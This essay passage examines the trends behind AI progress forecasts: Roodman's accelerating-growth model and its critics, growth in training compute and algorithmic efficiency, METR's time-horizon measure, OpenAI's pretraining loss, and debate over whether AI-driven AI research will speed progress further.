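growth rate = s × y^B

Here s and B are constants. If B were zero, growth would be exponential. The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent.

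Such acceleration occurs because many people can use an idea at once. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and stock of ideas, the extra workers and machines double output and the better ideas double it again, so output rises fourfold. If people reinvest the larger output in the same way, every input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold.

If this kind of growth continued, it would become infinite at a definite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues obtained a similar result for world population and gave the date, apparently as a joke, as Friday 13 November 2026. When that day passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

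Roodman found that world economic growth since 1990 has also been slower and steadier than his model predicts from earlier history, and the gap has widened since he wrote. On his fitted line, the world economy should have grown by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026 and should now be growing by more than 8 per cent a year. It actually grew by roughly a fifth and is now growing by about 3 per cent a year.

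Roodman does not know whether this is a permanent change or a pause that could last a century. He points out that earlier slowdowns ended, and that standard economic models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology improves at a steady rate. However, his model has trouble with sudden change in both directions. It also gave a low probability to output as high as that of 1820, 1870 and 1913, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a break from the earlier pattern rather than part of a smooth acceleration.

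In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, his colleague Tom Davidson offers an explanation of both the long acceleration and the steadier growth since. If ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues report, steady growth requires a steadily growing population to look for them. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas, so growth accelerated. When richer families began to have fewer children, higher output no longer led to a larger population and the feedback stopped.

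The American record partly conflicts with this explanation. US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet output per person grew by a steady 1.7 per cent a year on average, probably because a growing share of people went into research and Americans used ideas from abroad. Both sources of growth are limited. Davidson's account therefore implies that growth should eventually slow if the number of researchers stops rising, and could accelerate again if greater output could once more produce more researchers. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way this could happen.

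### How the measures can disagree

People who disagree about acceleration often measure different things. Kurzweil relies on computation per dollar and the time between milestones, while Gordon and Nordhaus rely on productivity. Hanson and Roodman use total world output, which also rises as population grows. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the long acceleration Hanson and Roodman find is largely an acceleration in population growth.

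Computing power per dollar rose 11,200-fold from 2005 to 2023 by Kurzweil's figures, while American output per hour rose by about 30 per cent. Both figures can be accurate because computing is a small part of the economy and each doubling of computing power may add only a little to what people produce.

Some of the disagreement is about what "accelerating" means. Yearly output per American has grown at a constant rate of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, so by an economist's standard growth has not accelerated. But the amount added each year is now about 30 times as large as it was in 1820.

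American output per person and life expectancy do not support Kurzweil's claim that progress from 2000 to 2014 would match that of the whole twentieth century. Output per person rose about sevenfold in that century and by about 15 per cent from 2000 to 2014. Life expectancy rose by about 30 years in the century and by about two years from 2000 to 2014.

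## Which trends do AI forecasts rest on now?

AI forecasters now rely mainly on three trends: growth in the computation used to train models, in the efficiency of algorithms, and in the difficulty of the tasks models can complete. All three have been much faster than Moore's law. But the records cover only a few years, and much of the growth in computation comes from spending that can't keep rising at its recent rate.

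### From cheap hardware to training runs

Earlier forecasters asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. By 2024, a $1,000 graphics card could do more than 10^14 8-bit calculations per second, although Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 200 times Moravec's.

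Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. Developers now create AI software by training neural networks, which takes far more computation than using the finished model to answer a question. They also don't have to wait for prices to fall, because a company with enough money can buy 100,000 chips at once. The date when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing is therefore a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

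In a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra started from the brain's computing power, as earlier forecasters had, but used it to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending separately, and arrived at a median date of about 2050 for such a model.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, it doubles about every five months. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

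### How little of the growth is Moore's law

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, growth was about sixfold.

If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year doubling from Moore's law supplies a factor of only 1.4, and other sources must supply the remaining factor of about 1.8. Over five years, computing power would rise 98-fold, with Moore's law accounting for a factor of 5.7 and everything else for a factor of 17. Even this overstates the contribution of Moore's law, because transistor density has doubled only about every 2.8 years, or grown 1.3-fold a year.

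An earlier Epoch AI study found the same 2.5-fold growth in the performance of leading AI supercomputers. According to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary, the number of chips in these machines grew 1.6-fold a year. Faster chips must have supplied the other factor of about 1.6. If chip sales follow the same pattern, their growth breaks down roughly like this:

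| Source of growth | Factor per year | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.6 | Shortages of money, factories or electricity |
| Denser transistors | 1.3 | Physical limits and the rising cost of each new generation |
| Specialised design, lower precision and larger chips | 1.2 | Numbers can't have less than one bit, and most of the chip is already specialised |

Lower precision has the clearest limit. Moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves the number of bits three times, and each halving can roughly double a chip's speed. Only two more halvings are possible, down to 1 bit, and models may not work well with so few values. Until then, lower precision multiplies chip speed by only about 1.2 a year, because Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to spread widely.

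Higher spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in the performance of leading AI supercomputers, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI reported that their performance doubled every nine months and their cost every 13, so spending contributed 9/13 of the growth. Performance per dollar doubled only about every 29 months (1/9 − 1/13 ≈ 1/29).

This source of growth can run out too. Six of the largest data-centre operators were on track to spend roughly $700 billion in 2026. If that amount doubled every 13 months, it would equal the annual output of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion, in about eight years. Financing may become difficult much sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow,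 raise money from investors or use their savings. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold each year would still grow, but only as fast as performance per dollar.

Growth in chip sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Companies have also been concentrating their chips in larger data centres. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest sites can grow faster than the total supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

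### Doing more with the same computation

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation developers need to reach a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 6 × 10^25 operations to train today using 10^25 operations a year from now. Forecasters often multiply this gain by the growth in training compute to get "effective compute". Fivefold growth in training compute and sixfold growth in efficiency give 30-fold growth in effective compute.

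Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, gives algorithms even more credit, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than a fifth of Grok 4's total, and some of them still advanced the frontier. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have expected them to be weaker than a model from the year before. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high, so analysts who relied on them probably gave compute too much credit. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

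In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) tried to find out which improvements mattered most. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were largely independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

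Patel and Han's figure is far below sixfold a year, but their largest experiments used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than a run of 10^26. They point out that many design improvements helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible. Their experiments also used only public methods and left out later stages of training.

Some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scales, which makes it hard to separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design saves 10 per cent at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If companies stopped increasing the size of their training runs, they would miss such gains, and algorithmic progress would slow too. Davidson thinks the effect on current measurements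 is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time.

Data could also become a limit. Patel and Han write that developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so much. If AI-generated text can't usefully add to it, the main source of progress in their experiments would stall. They have no particular reason to expect this, but they didn't test it.

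### Measuring what models can do

Computation and efficiency are inputs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the results with a quantity called the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

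1. Researchers collect tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research, with results that a computer can score.
2. People with relevant skills do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. It estimates the time for tasks that nobody has completed under test conditions.
3. The model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, which shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

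The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls. When t = h, the chance is 50 per cent. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, and 20 per cent of the time on tasks four times as long. The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, so a model with a horizon of five hours may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

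METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and had reached about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and tenfold at the second.

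Extending the original trend by 20 months from March 2025 gives a horizon of about seven hours, roughly a quarter of what METR measured. The measured horizon doubled every 4.2 months on average over that period. The extrapolated figure was too low, whereas Kurzweil's projections for computation per dollar and clock speed were too high.

Some of the change in the trend comes from METR's choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, including GPT-5, whose estimate rose by 55 per cent. Over three years, doubling every 165 days gives 100-fold growth, while doubling every 131 days gives 330-fold. METR says the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and that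 it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

METR also had little evidence about the longest tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of those. The best models could already do most of the tasks, so estimates of these models' time horizons were very uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, with a range from 2.8 to 12 hours.

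In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how this uncertainty affects forecasts. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast "much too conservative". But the range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours on its harder tasks, which was close to her original prediction, though models could still improve before the year ended.

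### From test tasks to real work

Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers, works best on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Those tasks are also the easiest to include in a test, so test results may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work.

METR has tested models on work that is hard to check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's *Notes* reports that software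 project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard automated test.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is much larger than most forecasters assume. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do tasks for their own employees. Naam compared these data with horizons he inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

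A gap of that size would not matter much to a long-range forecast if both horizons grew equally fast. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of about 18 months. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If this continues, the horizon on real work will fall further behind the horizon on tests. Four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, and part of the gap may come from converting ECI scores into hours. Some of the tasks employees gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

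### The fall in pretraining loss

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and usually largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. As Sebastian Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct token. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.34. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 1.4 in this example.

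*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Jakub Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on some of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers progress in prediction the key to understanding progress in AI. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that the models gave the correct token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and by 17 per cent a year afterwards.

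Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computation, would have suggested a slowdown. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computation removes a fixed percentage of the loss that training can still eliminate, so each reduction is smaller than the last.

One of several explanations for the break comes from a commenter called gw (2026), who thinks in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company applied two years of research at once and used computing power it already had, so the steep fall would be temporary. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits gw's account.

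Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a flaw in the measurement, and that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and it is unclear whether the published figures were adjusted for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an unadjusted change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the 2026 break look sharper. But the change alone could not explain a faster fall two years later.

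Forecasts based on loss also leave out everything a model learns after pretraining. Ben Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning. On METR's revised tasks, the time horizon rose more than 20-fold, from about five minutes for GPT-4o to about two hours for o3.

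In 2026 the measures disagreed the other way round. OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend, but ECI and a similar index of METR's did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers, which the loss does not capture.

### AI that does AI research

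Kurzweil's theory centres on feedback in which better tools help to build still better ones. This feedback would be much stronger if AI models could do the research that improves them, which METR investigated at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

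The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI was not yet good enough then to help much with research. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed, but only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have expanded its use of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

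Epoch AI found some support for the idea that reinforcement learning caused the 2024 acceleration. Three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of test. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic too, forecasters should expect growth to continue at the new rate, whereas if the cause is AI doing AI research, growth should keep speeding up as the models improve.

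Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three links:

1. More capable models do more of the work of AI researchers.
2. The extra work raises total research effort, provided that researchers also have enough computation for their experiments.
3. More research effort produces more capable models.

Progress can accelerate on its own even with a fixed number of chips, but only if the whole loop is strong enough to make each round of improvement faster than the last. Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for the first link considerably, the third somewhat and the second only a little. The third link has to overcome ideas getting harder to find. For this reason, research effort in the chip industry had to grow 18-fold just to keep progress steady.

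The second link depends on how much research can proceed without more computation. Experiments that AI can't shorten limit how much research can speed up, just as tests in people limit drug development. If these experiments take a fraction s of research time, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1/s. If AI has already doubled the speed of research, s must be below one half, but it could still be a quarter, which would limit the total speedup to fourfold. Davidson therefore thinks a shortage of computation could plausibly become an obstacle later, even though it has not stopped the acceleration so far.

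### How far to extend the curves

A time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in late 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would get there in mid-2030. Forecasts of human-level AI differ by much more than these two dates do, so the choice of doubling time can't explain all of the disagreement. People also disagree about whether success on software tasks with checkable answers will carry over to other work.

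Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check proofs, and parts of AI research share this advantage. Patel and Han cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data by training models and comparing the results. It is harder to check whether a research question is worth studying.

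Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast in November 2026, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He still saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself until it surpasses every human expert, would happen before 2029. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil had argued that AI research needs computation and data as well as researchers, so automating the researchers would not be enough to cause explosive progress. His main disagreement with Patel is therefore about something close to Davidson's second link.

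A simple model by Thomas Kwa, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, falls between these two views. It predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development by around 2032.

The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026. The survey asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The milestone is demanding because AI doesn't reach it until it masters the last of these occupations. The panel also answered before the advances in mathematics that changed Patel's mind and before METR reported the 3.6-month doubling time.
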